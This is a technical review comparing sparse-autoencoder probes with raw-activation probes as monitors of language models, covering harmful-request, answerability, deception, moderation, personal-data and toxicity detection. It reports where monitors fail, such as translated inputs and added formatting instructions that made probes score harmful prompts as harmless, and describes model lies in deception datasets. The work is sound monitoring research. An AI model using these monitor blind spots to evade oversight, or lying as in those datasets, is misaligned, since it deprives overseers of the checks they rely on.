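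They also trained an ordinary linear probe on the reconstruction x̂, which has as many coordinates as the raw activation. This probe could draw on any number of latents. With the original SAEs, its AUROC was 0.002 below the raw probe's on held-out source data and 0.048 below it on target data. With the fine-tuned SAEs, the gaps were 0.002 and 0.039. The raw probe put about one in 1,000 pairs of target examples in the wrong order, compared with about one in 20 for the reconstruction probe with the original SAEs and one in 25 with the fine-tuned SAEs. Testing only on source data would have missed most of this loss.

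Smith and colleagues infer from this that SAEs discard relevant information. But that information might still be present in the reconstructed target activations, along a direction that the source data did not reveal. A probe trained on reconstructions of the target data could show whether it is.

The raw probe scored 0.999, which also left almost no room for an SAE probe to do better. The experiment shows that SAEs can hurt transfer, but not how they perform when a raw probe fails.

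### What the SAEs contributed to the raw probe's success

The raw probe did so well partly because the team had used SAEs to clean the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated Alpaca from HarmBench seemed to respond to question marks, since the harmful examples were all instructions while Alpaca also contained questions. The datasets also differed in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the final comparison. They acknowledge that without this cleaning, the raw probe would presumably have learned the shortcuts and transferred less well.

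Sparse probes would not necessarily have done better on the uncleaned data. The question-mark latent was among the best at separating the classes, so selecting latents by mean difference would probably have included it. The SAE helped because a person could inspect the latent and recognise the problem.

Smith and colleagues offer four explanations for the poor transfer and suspect that several apply at once:

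- Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help. The category may depend on the values of whoever labelled the data, although the raw probe's good transfer would then be surprising.
- The function may be simple, but the SAE may not have learned the concepts cleanly.
- Some of the necessary directions may be missing from the dictionary, so that the probe has to approximate them with other latents.
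- The dictionary may represent shortcuts as well as it represents the true signal, so limiting the number of latents does nothing to favour the signal.

Better SAE training could fix unclear or missing latents, but it could not help with a concept that is inherently complicated. If the dictionary represents shortcuts well, developers could delete the latents that look like shortcuts. The team had in effect already removed the shortcuts for both kinds of probe by cleaning the data.

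### A toolkit with and without SAE probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested many more tasks, using 113 two-class datasets. The tasks included predicting whether a message was spam, whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page and whether one sentence entailed another. The main probes used the last token of each text at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The SAE probes read the 16 or 128 latents whose mean activations differed most between the two classes.

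With many SAEs and many values of k, some SAE probe will beat the raw probe on any given test set by luck. To guard against this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose methods using validation data. They began with five methods for raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation AUROC and measured its AUROC on the test data. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes added to the options. The change in test AUROC measures what the SAE probes contribute.

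With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, which would have slightly lowered the average test AUROC. The team had expected SAEs to be more useful under difficult conditions and tested four such conditions.

| Difficulty | What they varied | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkit with and without SAE probes |
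| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | Toolkit with and without SAE probes |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | Raw logistic regression and one SAE probe |
| Changed inputs | Test inputs altered in eight datasets | Raw logistic regression and one SAE probe |

SAE probes did not help on average under any of these conditions. At the smallest training sizes, many methods had a perfect validation score and the team broke ties in favour of SAE probes, so the toolkit results there partly reflect that rule. But SAE probes also did worse on average under each of the four conditions in a direct comparison without the toolkit. A replication on Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results but did not include changed inputs.

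Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat probes on raw activations on a larger share of datasets when the SAE probes used max-pooling to read every token. More than half of that gain disappeared when they were compared with an attention probe on raw activations.

### A latent for "living room" that was inactive on French

Performance on changed inputs matters most for a monitor, but the team tested it on only eight datasets. Logistic regression on raw activations transferred better overall than a probe on SAE latents. Two of the datasets had existing, harder test versions, for grammar and logical entailment. The team translated the test texts of three more into other languages, and altered the names or substituted cartoon characters in the last three, which asked about historical figures. Each test used 300 altered examples and the same SAE, which had 131,000 latents, about 114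 of them active on an average token. The team compared raw logistic regression directly with this one SAE because validation data from the source could not be used to predict which method would transfer.

They examined three tasks on which the SAE probe did badly to see whether shortcuts were responsible. For each task, they took the eight latents with the largest mean differences and had a language model describe them. OpenAI's o1 then ranked the latents by relevance to the task, with instructions to put likely shortcuts last. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUROC on the altered data by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another, both small gains compared with the drop from source to target data. Pruning did not help on the third task, identifying whether a historical figure was a politician.

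One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in text, with English training data and French test data. The best latent appeared to respond to mentions of living rooms, but its AUROC fell from about 0.99 on English to 0.64 on French. When the team translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on English and completely inactive on French.

This latent responds to the right thing in English, so it isn't a shortcut in the usual sense. But the SAE represented the English phrase separately from its translations, perhaps because it was trained mostly on English text. Choosing different latents would not have fixed the probe. The eight candidates had AUROCs from 0.45 to 0.65 on the French data, and the highest was for a latent described as relating to laboratory equipment. A monitor would have the same problem if it used a latent for requests to build a weapon that was active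 only when the request was in English. Inspecting the latent's description or its behaviour on English data would not reveal the fault.

On other datasets, sparse probes did find shortcuts. One latent distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82, apparently because it responded to full stops. The ChatGPT texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones more often in a space. Another latent, which seemed to track text length, separated three categories of news from the rest with AUROCs of about 0.99. These cases support the explanation that dictionaries represent shortcuts as well as signal, so even a probe that uses a single latent can rely on a shortcut.

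One result was encouraging for sparsity. In CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent seemed to respond to bad grammar, and many of its apparent mistakes were errors in the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the vote contradicted the original label in 25% of cases. On sentences with wrong labels, a probe on the single latent was more accurate than a probe on 128 latents, plausibly because a one-latent probe has too little freedom to learn the errors. The 128-latent probe was considerably more accurate than the probe on raw activations. On all sentences, the three probes had about the same accuracy.

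### Answerable and unanswerable questions

The living-room task depends on a particular phrase. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) studies a more abstract property, whether a question can be answered from the accompanying text or the model's own knowledge. A monitor could use this property to flag answers that a model is likely to invent.

In one study, researchers trained probes on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages and questions, using an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model. Each SAE probe read one of 131,000 latents. They then tested the probes on four other datasets. IDK resembles SQuAD, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions. The equations dataset contains problems whose results may depend on an undefined variable, and the celebrity dataset contains questions about the age of either a famous actor or someone with an invented name.

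At layer 31, the best latents reached about 80% accuracy on SQuAD, compared with about 90% for the raw probe. Transfer was uneven for both. Several latents and the raw probe did well on equations. A few of the leading latents matched the raw probe on IDK, and a few did well on celebrities, where the raw probe did badly. The latents did poorly on BoolQ. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports that SAE features ranged overall from almost random to better than raw probes. Using BoolQ as the source instead made results considerably worse in many cases. BoolQ had only one type of unanswerable question, made by pairing a question with the wrong passage.

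These results are less favourable to SAEs than they may appear, because the latents that beat the raw probe were the best of several candidates, and picking them required labels from the target data. Every dataset had some latent that could detect answerability with more than 80% accuracy, but at layer 20, training on SQuAD did not select the ones that worked for BoolQ, equations and celebrities. Yoo and Skapars had the same difficulty with principal components. Groups of up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did no better than the best single latent on the other datasets.

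Heindrich and colleagues also report accuracy at a fixed threshold rather than AUROC, so some of the failures may come from a shift in all the scores rather than from poor ranking.

Heindrich and colleagues' main results don't test the sparsifying step, because their probes read pre-activations. A pre-activation is wᵢ · x + cᵢ, where wᵢ is a row of the encoder matrix W, so a probe on a single pre-activation is a linear probe on the raw activations x, with its direction set by the SAE. When Heindrich and colleagues included the sparsifying step, they found fewer useful latents, but some still transferred well. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* also tries pre-activations, on the grounds that a TopK step with 64 active latents destroys some information.

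In this experiment, ten probes on raw activations, each trained on a different sample of SQuAD, varied widely in accuracy on the other datasets, although their weights pointed in similar directions. A probe on a single latent has a fixed direction and only has to learn a scale and an offset, so it should be less sensitive to the training sample, provided that the same latent is selected each time.

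### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

SAEs also show no advantage in the published comparisons on deception. Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried SAE probes in its 2025 work on deceptive behaviour and found that linear probes on raw activations did better.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) made a newer comparison on Gemma 2 27B in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained probes on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four other kinds of lie. In the first, the model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In the second, it conceals that it knows the user's gender. The other two involve dangerous subjects, on which the model either picks a wrong answer or denies knowing the right one. The SAE probes could use all 131,072 latents.

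The table gives AUROCs for logistic regression. The probes in the last two columns were trained and tested on the same kind of lie, using the model's activations after an added question about whether its last response was deceptive.

| Kind of lie | Raw, trained on DolusChat | SAE, trained on DolusChat | Raw, same kind of lie | SAE, same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
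| Concealed knowledge of gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers on dangerous subjects | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denied knowledge of dangerous subjects | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Unlike the DeepMind experiment, this one left plenty of room for improvement, but the SAE did not improve the scores. Its features preserved almost as much usable evidence as the raw activations, but a probe trained on DolusChat did not detect it in either. Half of the transferred scores are close to chance, and the raw and SAE probes never differ by more than 0.05, so the table does not show that either is better. The SAE also preserved a direction that was misleading for denied knowledge, where both probes were well below chance, meaning that they tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

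At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the SAE probe caught fewer lies of each of the four kinds. Moustafa and colleagues do not report false-positive rates for that threshold, so this may only mean that the probe's scores were lower overall.

### Poor dictionaries, one layer and complicated concepts

Defenders of SAEs can reply that the dictionaries in these experiments were poor. Fine-tuning on chat data helped in the DeepMind study, and the living-room latent clearly represented its concept too narrowly. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows in a toy model that an SAE with too few active latents mixes correlated features into the same latent, and that the mixing gets worse the further the number falls below the correct one. Nobody knows the correct number for a language model, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs with more active latents made better probes, whereas dictionary size hardly mattered.

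Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, including TopK and JumpReLU, on Gemma 2 2B. Probes built on newer designs performed slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Although designers had improved reconstruction at a given level of sparsity, this apparently did little for probing.

Another objection is that most of these experiments used a single layer. A model might represent a concept with a few features at one layer and spread it over many at another. This would hurt a sparse probe more, because a raw probe can combine many weak signals. Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 because it was the best layer for the raw methods, which may have put SAEs at a disadvantage. A fairer test would use source data to select the best layer for each method. The layer did matter in the answerability study, where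 transfer was generally worse at layer 20 than at layer 31, but this was true of raw probes as well.

Another possibility is that the concepts themselves are not sparse. A linear probe can represent harmful intent with one direction, but that direction may be a sum of hundreds of dictionary vectors. The results on Gemma fit this explanation. For almost all of the 113 datasets, accuracy on source data rose as the probe used more latents, usually without a sharp jump that would indicate a single decisive latent. Heindrich and colleagues found that larger groups of latents resembled the raw probe more closely, which they consider weak evidence that raw probes combine many more general features.

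A reader of the DeepMind report suggested that the model may have its own concept of harm, which matches the benchmark's definition in, say, 98% of cases. An SAE could represent the model's concept perfectly and still make a worse probe for the benchmark's definition than raw activations do. The reader proposed testing SAEs on predictions of the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse. This is a reasonable defence of SAEs as a tool for studying models, but it is less help to a developer whose monitor has to apply a human definition of harm.

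### Whether sparsity itself is to blame

The experiments give good evidence that probes on current SAEs, with latents chosen from source data, seldom transfer better than well-trained raw probes. They give much weaker evidence that sparsity is the cause. The DeepMind team's probe on SAE reconstructions was not sparse, yet its AUROC on new data fell by 0.04 to 0.05, so the SAE hurt performance even without the 20-latent limit.

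Other sparse or low-dimensional rules have transferred well, including Yoo and Skapars' probes on a few well-chosen principal components and Aaronson and colleagues' census model. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that SAEs failed on new combinations of familiar concepts, while sparse coding, which searches for a sparse combination separately for each input, succeeded. So discarding most of an activation need not hurt transfer if the right part is kept.

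A better dictionary would not be enough to find that part. Identifying the best principal components and the best answerability latents required labelled target data. Mean difference and L1 selection use only source labels, and a clean latent for a shortcut scores as well on those labels as a clean latent for harm. An SAE that represented every concept perfectly would still have given Smith and colleagues a question-mark latent, and someone would still have had to notice that it was a shortcut.

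## Tasks on which sparse features transferred better

Kantamneni and colleagues mostly gave their SAE probes only the latents at a text's last token. Other teams used latents from every token, and on some tasks their probes then performed better on unfamiliar inputs than probes on raw activations. Their tasks include detecting personal data, toxic language and requests about bioweapons. However, some of the raw-activation probes in these comparisons were weak, and one team reported no raw-activation probe.

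### Taking the maximum over tokens

Max-pooling reduces each latent to one number per text, the highest value it reaches on any token:

mᵢ = max over tokens t of zᵢ(t)

Logistic regression then takes the values mᵢ as input. Suppose a latent represents dangerous pathogens, and a harmful message of 100 tokens mentions one in a single token. The latent's value is 5 on that token and 0 on the other 99, so its maximum is 5 and its average is 0.05. On a harmless message about washing hands, the same latent is 0.1 on every token, so its maximum and average are both 0.1. The harmful message therefore ranks higher by maximum, as it should, but lower by average.

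Max-pooling over tokens works for a sparse latent because the latent stays near zero when its concept is absent. A raw coordinate varies even then, because many concepts contribute to it. Suppose the mention of a pathogen raises one raw coordinate by 1, and the rest of the content makes that coordinate vary from token to token like a standard normal variable. Without the mention, the coordinate's maximum over 100 tokens averages about 2.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.43 between messages. Adding 1 at a single token raises the average maximum by only about 0.04, because another token usually has the highest value. The maxima of different coordinates also tend to come from different tokens, so the pooled vector mixes activations that never occurred together.

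A raw probe can avoid this by computing w · x for each token and then taking the highest score. Kramár and colleagues' probe for long prompts did something similar with ten-token windows. But learning w requires labels, whereas an SAE provides thousands of candidate directions without them.

With max-pooling, moving from short prompts to long conversations can raise the false-positive rate even if the latent behaves the same on each token. A latent that is wrongly active on one token in 1,000 will be active somewhere in about 10% of 100-token texts and 63% of 1,000-token texts.

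### Anthropic's bioweapons classifier

Max-pooled SAE probes go back to 2024, when Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic tried to detect harmful prompts about bioweapons. They reported their results, which they described as preliminary, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained the probes on synthetic prompts and the SAEs on a mixture with extra biology text. On synthetic test prompts, the max-pooled SAE probe did about as well as a probe on raw activations or slightly better.

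The gap was wider on a harder version of one test set, translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in formats such as base64. On this version, the SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw probe 0.90. But the raw probe was slightly better on prompts written by people, and this result matters more for a monitor because its inputs will mostly come from people.

Bricken and colleagues suspected that max-pooling had made the classifier overfit to the synthetic data, because it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt as the last token does. They also used the SAE to find a shortcut that the SAE probe had learned. One latent responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as a word limit or italic headings, and its activation strongly shifted the probe's score towards harmless. When they added such instructions to 300 harmful training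 prompts, both the SAE probe and the raw probe scored almost all of them as harmless.

Kantamneni and colleagues object that this study's raw baseline took the maximum of each coordinate, which works poorly. In their test on 60 datasets, the share won by max-pooled SAE probes fell from 19.6% to 8.7% once attention probes were added to the comparison.

### OpenAI's moderation probes

Henk Tillman and Dan Mossing of OpenAI tested the method on several tasks in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025). Their SAE had 512,000 latents, with about 64 active on an average token. They trained it on activations from base GPT-4o, then fine-tuned it on conversations with the chat version. The tasks were to detect harassment and violence in 2,610 passages labelled by experts, to tell whether the model had answered an obscure factual question correctly,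 and to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The SAE probe used the 1,000 max-pooled latents that differed most between the classes, and the raw probe used the last token's activations.

When the training and test data came from the same source, the SAE probe generally had the higher AUROC, except on film reviews with few training examples. Tillman and Mossing think the last token contains most of the information about a review's sentiment, so the other tokens mainly add noise. An SAE probe that read only the last token did better on the reviews than the max-pooled one.

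The gain on the other tasks seems to come from combining the SAE's directions with the maximum, not from setting most values to zero. Taking the maximum of each raw coordinate made the raw probe worse, as the pathogen example would predict. Taking the maximum of the SAE's pre-activations, before the step that sets most of them to zero, worked about as well as taking the maximum of the latents. The maximum already ignores small values, which may be why removing them first makes little difference.

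The transfer tests covered only harassment and violence, each under two shifts, one from English to other languages and one between single prompts and conversations. In two of these four cases, the max-pooled SAE probe did worse on the unfamiliar data than a raw-activation probe with the same AUROC on familiar data. The SAE probe did poorly on the shift from English to other languages, while the methods performed more similarly on the other shift.

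Comparing probes at equal in-distribution AUROC shows how well their performance carries over to unfamiliar data, but a developer usually has a fixed number of labelled examples. Suppose that with 100 examples, a raw probe has an AUROC of 0.85 on familiar data and 0.80 on unfamiliar data, while an SAE probe has 0.90 and 0.82. If the raw probe needs 500 examples to reach 0.90 and then scores 0.84 on unfamiliar data, the SAE probe transfers worse at equal in-distribution AUROC. A developer with only 100 examples should still choose the SAE probe, because it scores higher on unfamiliar data than a raw probe trained on the same number of examples.

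### Asking a question before probing

A method that needs no SAE worked more consistently for Tillman and Mossing. After each passage, they added a question, such as whether the passage contained violence, and an instruction to answer yes or no. They then applied an ordinary raw probe to the activation at the last token, just before the answer. In all four cases, this prompted probe matched or beat the unprompted raw probe on unfamiliar data when the two had equal in-distribution AUROC. It also needed the fewest labelled examples.

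They suggest that the question causes the model to combine relevant information from the whole passage at the last token. Max-pooling also collects information from the whole passage, but it doesn't use the model's own computation to combine it. This would explain why adding an SAE to the prompted probe didn't substantially improve it.

The main disadvantage of a prompted probe is that the model must process the passage again, whereas an unprompted probe reads activations the model has already computed. Putting the question only at the end limits the extra computation when a developer monitors many categories, because the model can process the passage once and then a short question for each category. In these tests, also describing the task before the passage helped only slightly.

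The evidence on false answers is less encouraging. Tillman and Mossing did not test transfer on that task, but Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) tested it on a related one in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. They trained probes on Llama-2 7B with RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people had marked statements that the supplied documents did not support. On RAGTruth, logistic regression on raw activations had an AUROC of 0.80 and an SAE classifier had 0.71. On SQuAD, both scored about chance, at 0.51 and 0.48.

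Part of the success on RAGTruth came from a shortcut. The dataset contains three kinds of task, and answers based on JSON data contained errors much more often than the rest. Labeling every JSON-based answer false and every other answer correct, without using the text of the answers, gave an AUROC of 0.71.

### Personal data in messages to Rakuten

The clearest practical success for SAE probes comes from Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agent before processing them further. The developers could not train on real messages for privacy reasons, so they trained the probes on synthetic text in English and Japanese. They tested the probes on real messages, which varied more in format and length and contained a different mix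 of personal data.

The probes read activations from layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, which ran alongside the agent's main model. Each probe classified every token as one of the four kinds of personal data or none, so no pooling was needed. The SAE had 32,768 latents, eight times the number of raw coordinates, and its training text included Japanese.

Recall fell much less for the SAE probe than for the raw probe when the test data changed from synthetic to real messages. Attention probes transferred better than the raw probe but worse than the SAE probe, even after Goodfire tried many settings and several designs. One of these attention probes took SAE latents as input, so the latents alone do not explain the result.

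Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. Its main comparison also used different classifiers, a random forest on the latents and XGBoost on the raw activations, although Goodfire also tested a random forest on the raw activations. Both classifiers combine many decision trees, which split the data on one input at a time. This suits latents better than raw activations, where the evidence usually lies along a direction that combines many coordinates. In the Anthropic study, decision trees also did better on latents than on raw activations, but logistic regression beat the trees.

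As a conventional alternative to the SAE probe, Goodfire fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model considerably smaller than Llama-3.1-8B, on the same synthetic data. DeBERTa matched the SAE probe when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens, and beat it when covering half of them was enough. Goodfire's case for the SAE probe is that developers can inspect the latents and can add more probes to a model that is already running with almost no extra computation. Rakuten deployed the SAE probe, so it was good enough for use, but the experiment does not show that sparse features were necessary.

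### Toxicity latents found in English

The Qwen team, which develops the Qwen models at Alibaba, used an even simpler classifier in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). For each latent, it calculated

Δᵢ = Pr(latent i is active somewhere | toxic) − Pr(latent i is active somewhere | clean)

The team kept between one and ten latents with the largest differences and called a text toxic if any of them was active on any token. This is max-pooling with a threshold of zero and no learned weights. The team used Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, whose SAEs had about 32,000 and 64,000 latents. In each of 13 languages, it chose latents on 4,000 examples and tested on 1,000, half of them toxic.

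On English, the rule reached an F1 score above 0.90 with both models. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall, and a rule that flagged every text would score 0.67 on this test. Using more than a handful of latents hardly helped, and latents chosen with a tenth of the examples did nearly as well.

The team then applied the latents it had chosen using English data to the other languages. The latents worked well on several European languages, including Russian and French, but considerably less well on Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. Transfer was better and more stable in the larger model. The reported F1 for each language is from the layer that scored best on that language's test set, so a developer without labelled data in the target language should expect somewhat lower scores.

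*Qwen-Scope* includes no raw probe in these experiments, so they show that a few latents can transfer between languages but not that latents transfer better than raw activations. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does include one, for Gemma 2 models and five languages from the same toxicity collection. It summed each latent's activations over the tokens and recorded only whether the total exceeded 1. Probes trained on English scored 15–20% lower in F1 on other languages than probes trained on those languages. Across all transfers between languages, the SAE probes had the highest average F1, while the raw probes were more consistent. But the comparison was uneven, because the SAE probes used every token and the raw probes read only the last one.

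Research on harmful requests shows that raw probes can transfer between languages too. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, took one direction from raw activations in ten widely used languages and applied it to languages with much less text online, such as Swahili, Amharic and Khmer. The AUROC was mostly above 0.85, but harmful prompts scored lower in these languages, so thresholds from the original languages often fitted badly. One or two labelled examples per class in the new language were often enough to set a better threshold. The Qwen rule would be harder to fix this way. If a latent's pre-activation falls below the SAE's cut-off in a new language, the latent is zero, and no threshold on it can separate the classes.

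The choice of harmless examples can also make transfer look easier than it is. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026), raw probes on Qwen2.5-7B, trained on English, had an AUROC of at least 0.977 in all nine other languages when the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions. When the harmless prompts were worded like harmful ones, the AUROC was 0.993 in French but only 0.79 in Swahili and Telugu and 0.561 in Amharic. Translation quality did not fully explain the drop, since the Telugu and Vietnamese translations were about equally good but the AUROC in Vietnamese was 0.981. A test of toxicity latents would need similarly difficult clean texts to show that the latents respond to toxicity and not just to rude words.

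### Which conditions made the difference

Tillman and Mossing varied the pooling while keeping the SAE, the task and the data the same. Max-pooling helped except on film reviews, where the last token was already informative. Its effect on transfer is less certain. Bricken and colleagues found that max-pooling helped on synthetic prompts, but that reading only the last token was better on prompts written by people.

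Several studies also read more tokens when they switched to sparse features, which is a separate change. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) compare the favourable results of Gallifant and colleagues with the unfavourable results of Kantamneni and colleagues. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the choice of raw baseline matters, but that it can't be said to explain the whole disagreement until someone matches the model, data, feature selection and classifier.

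Researchers have also deliberately added label errors, with conflicting results. Goodfire mislabelled between 1% and 50% of the training data by replacing the label for one kind of personal data with the label for another. SAE probes generally performed better than raw-activation probes under these conditions, even on English. Kantamneni and colleagues found no average benefit from SAE probes when they flipped labels. Goodfire labelled single tokens and mostly used random forests, while Kantamneni and colleagues labelled whole texts and used logistic regression. Either difference could have affected the results.

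Goodfire suggests that token-level labels may favour SAE probes. These labels mark exactly where a name or address occurs, so the classifier can learn which latents are active there. With one label for a whole text, it has to separate the relevant latents from all the others that were active. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies trained the same probes on both kinds of label.

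Synthetic training data cannot by itself explain the SAE probe's advantage, because the change from synthetic to human text favoured the SAE probe at Rakuten but the raw probe at Anthropic. Goodfire suspects that the shift between its training and test data was larger than those in earlier work. It also gives the Japanese text as a possible cause, since Llama-3.1-8B does not officially support Japanese. On synthetic test data, SAE probes did better in Japanese and in the mixture of languages, while raw probes did better in English alone. But the Japanese test also used a different version of Llama and a different SAE, so these results do not isolate the effect of language.

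The case for small dictionaries is weaker. Goodfire argues that a large dictionary splits a concept into many narrow latents, and that a small training set may reveal only some of them. Its main SAE had eight latents per raw coordinate, compared with about 32 in most earlier work. But its Japanese SAE had 32 per coordinate and beat the raw probe, at least on synthetic data. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that dictionary size made little difference. Nobody has repeated the Rakuten test with only the dictionary size changed.

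There is better evidence that the dictionary's training affects how well probes transfer. Adding biology text to the training data improved the Anthropic probes on every test set except the one written by people. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that adding masking to SAE training substantially improved SAE probes on out-of-distribution data, though probes on raw activations still did better.

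## Why sparse features break on new combinations of concepts

Even a large SAE training set will not contain every combination of concepts that users produce. For example, a request about pathogens inside a tax form combines two subjects that may each appear often in the training data, but never together. Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that such combinations can cause both linear probes and SAEs to fail, because models store more concepts than their activations have dimensions.

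### More concepts than dimensions

Suppose an activation x is a sum of concept directions:

x = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₙaₙ

Here aᵢ is the direction for concept i and sᵢ is its strength, which is zero for most concepts on any one token. If the directions are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as concepts, a linear rule can recover every strength exactly. Any linear boundary in the strengths is then also linear in activation space.

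Language models probably represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition. The directions that represent the concepts then overlap, and many different sets of concept strengths add up to the same activation. The concepts can still be recovered from the activation if only a few are present at once, because usually only one of those sets is sparse.

Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, estimates how many dimensions are needed to recover the concepts. With n concepts and at most k present at once, a nonlinear method needs about k ln(n/k) dimensions, up to a constant factor. For a million concepts with 100 present, this formula gives 100 × ln 10,000, or about 920. Linear recovery needs about 20,000 because its requirement grows roughly with the square of k. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, which is between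 these two estimates.

These figures are rough. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments, the fitted constant was about 2, which would double the 920. The 20,000 figure is also for reading all million concepts linearly, whereas a monitor needs to read only one. A model may well give an important concept a fairly clean direction.

### A straight boundary that bends

An example with three concepts in two dimensions shows the problem. The concepts have directions a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (−1, −1) and strengths s₁, s₂ and s₃ between 0 and 1, with at most two concepts present at once. The monitor should raise an alarm when s₁ is above 0.5. The source data pair concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, while the target data pair concept 1 with concept 3.

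When concepts 1 and 2 are present, x = (s₁, s₂), so the correct rule is x₁ > 0.5. When concepts 2 and 3 are present, x₁ = −s₃, which is never positive, so the same rule raises no false alarms. A linear probe with enough source data will learn this rule and make almost no mistakes.

When concepts 1 and 3 are present, x = (s₁ − s₃, −s₃). If s₁ = 0.9 and s₃ = 0.6, the activation is (0.3, −0.6) and the probe doesn't flag it. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe misses 75% of the cases it should flag. The correct rule for this pair is x₁ − x₂ > 0.5. The full boundary is therefore vertical where x₂ is positive and slanted where x₂ is negative, with a bend at (0.5, 0), and the source data cover only the vertical part.

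The probe's AUROC on the new pair is still 0.85, so its ranking degrades much less than its recall. The activation still determines the answer, since each point in the plane has only one explanation that uses at most two concepts, but a linear rule cannot find that explanation for all three pairs.

### One pass or many steps

A standard SAE's encoder has a similar limitation because it applies its sparsifying step only once. With a ReLU, the latent for concept 1 has the form max(0, w · x + c). In the example, the latent max(0, x₁) equals s₁ on both source pairs, but on the activation (0.3, −0.6) it gives 0.3 instead of 0.9. Getting all three pairs right requires max(0, x₁, x₁ − x₂), which no single ReLU latent can compute, however much data the SAE is trained on.

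*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes an SAE as an "amortised" solution to a sparse inference problem. During training, the encoder learns a general mapping from activations to sparse codes, which it then uses to quickly approximate the best code for each activation. The resulting error, called the amortisation gap, vanishes only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return the best sparse code every time.

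Sparse coding solves the problem afresh for each input. Given a dictionary D, it looks for the code h that minimises

½‖x − Dh‖² + λ Σ |hᵢ|

This resembles the loss of an early SAE, but here the dictionary stays fixed and the search is over the code itself. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use an algorithm called FISTA, which works as follows:

1. Start with every entry of h at zero.
2. Compute x − Dh, the part of the activation that the code does not yet explain.
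3. Raise each entry whose dictionary vector points along that remainder, and lower each entry whose vector points against it.
4. Shrink every entry towards zero by a small fixed amount, and set to zero any that would cross it.
5. Move a little further in the direction of the last change, to speed things up, and return to step 2.

For the earlier activation (0.3, −0.6), with a very small λ and no negative strengths allowed, FISTA's first round gives concepts 1 and 3 a strength of about 0.1 each if the step size is one third. Their horizontal parts cancel, so the remainder still points partly along both concepts, and further rounds raise their strengths towards the correct values of 0.9 and 0.6. A one-pass encoder cannot make this correction. FISTA takes more computation, however, typically 100 to 300 rounds per input.

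### Withholding combinations on purpose

To test this, Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated synthetic activations from known concepts. They gave each example a few active concepts with random strengths, then used a random matrix to mix them into fewer dimensions. The label recorded whether concept 1's strength was above 0.5. Concept 1 appeared only with the first half of the other concepts in the source data, and only with the second half in the target data. A logistic probe then predicted the label from each method's codes. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

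FISTA with the true dictionary reached about 97% on the new combinations, whether there were 50 concepts or 10,000, so the information was recoverable. A developer doesn't have the true dictionary, so the more relevant test is FISTA with a dictionary learned from the data. This method alternates between solving for the codes and updating the dictionary. With up to 500 concepts, it reached 92%, against 83% for a linear probe. In a harder setting with 100 concepts, ten of them active, and 47 dimensions, it reached 88% against the probe's 68%, and every type of SAE did worse than the probe.

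The advantage did not last as the number of concepts grew. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also measured the average correlation between the codes and the true strengths, where 1 is perfect. For FISTA with a learned dictionary, this correlation fell to about 0.3 at 10,000 concepts, and the linear probe overtook FISTA on the new combinations. Sparse coding therefore succeeded on new combinations only when the problem was small or the dictionary was known, and neither is true for a language model.

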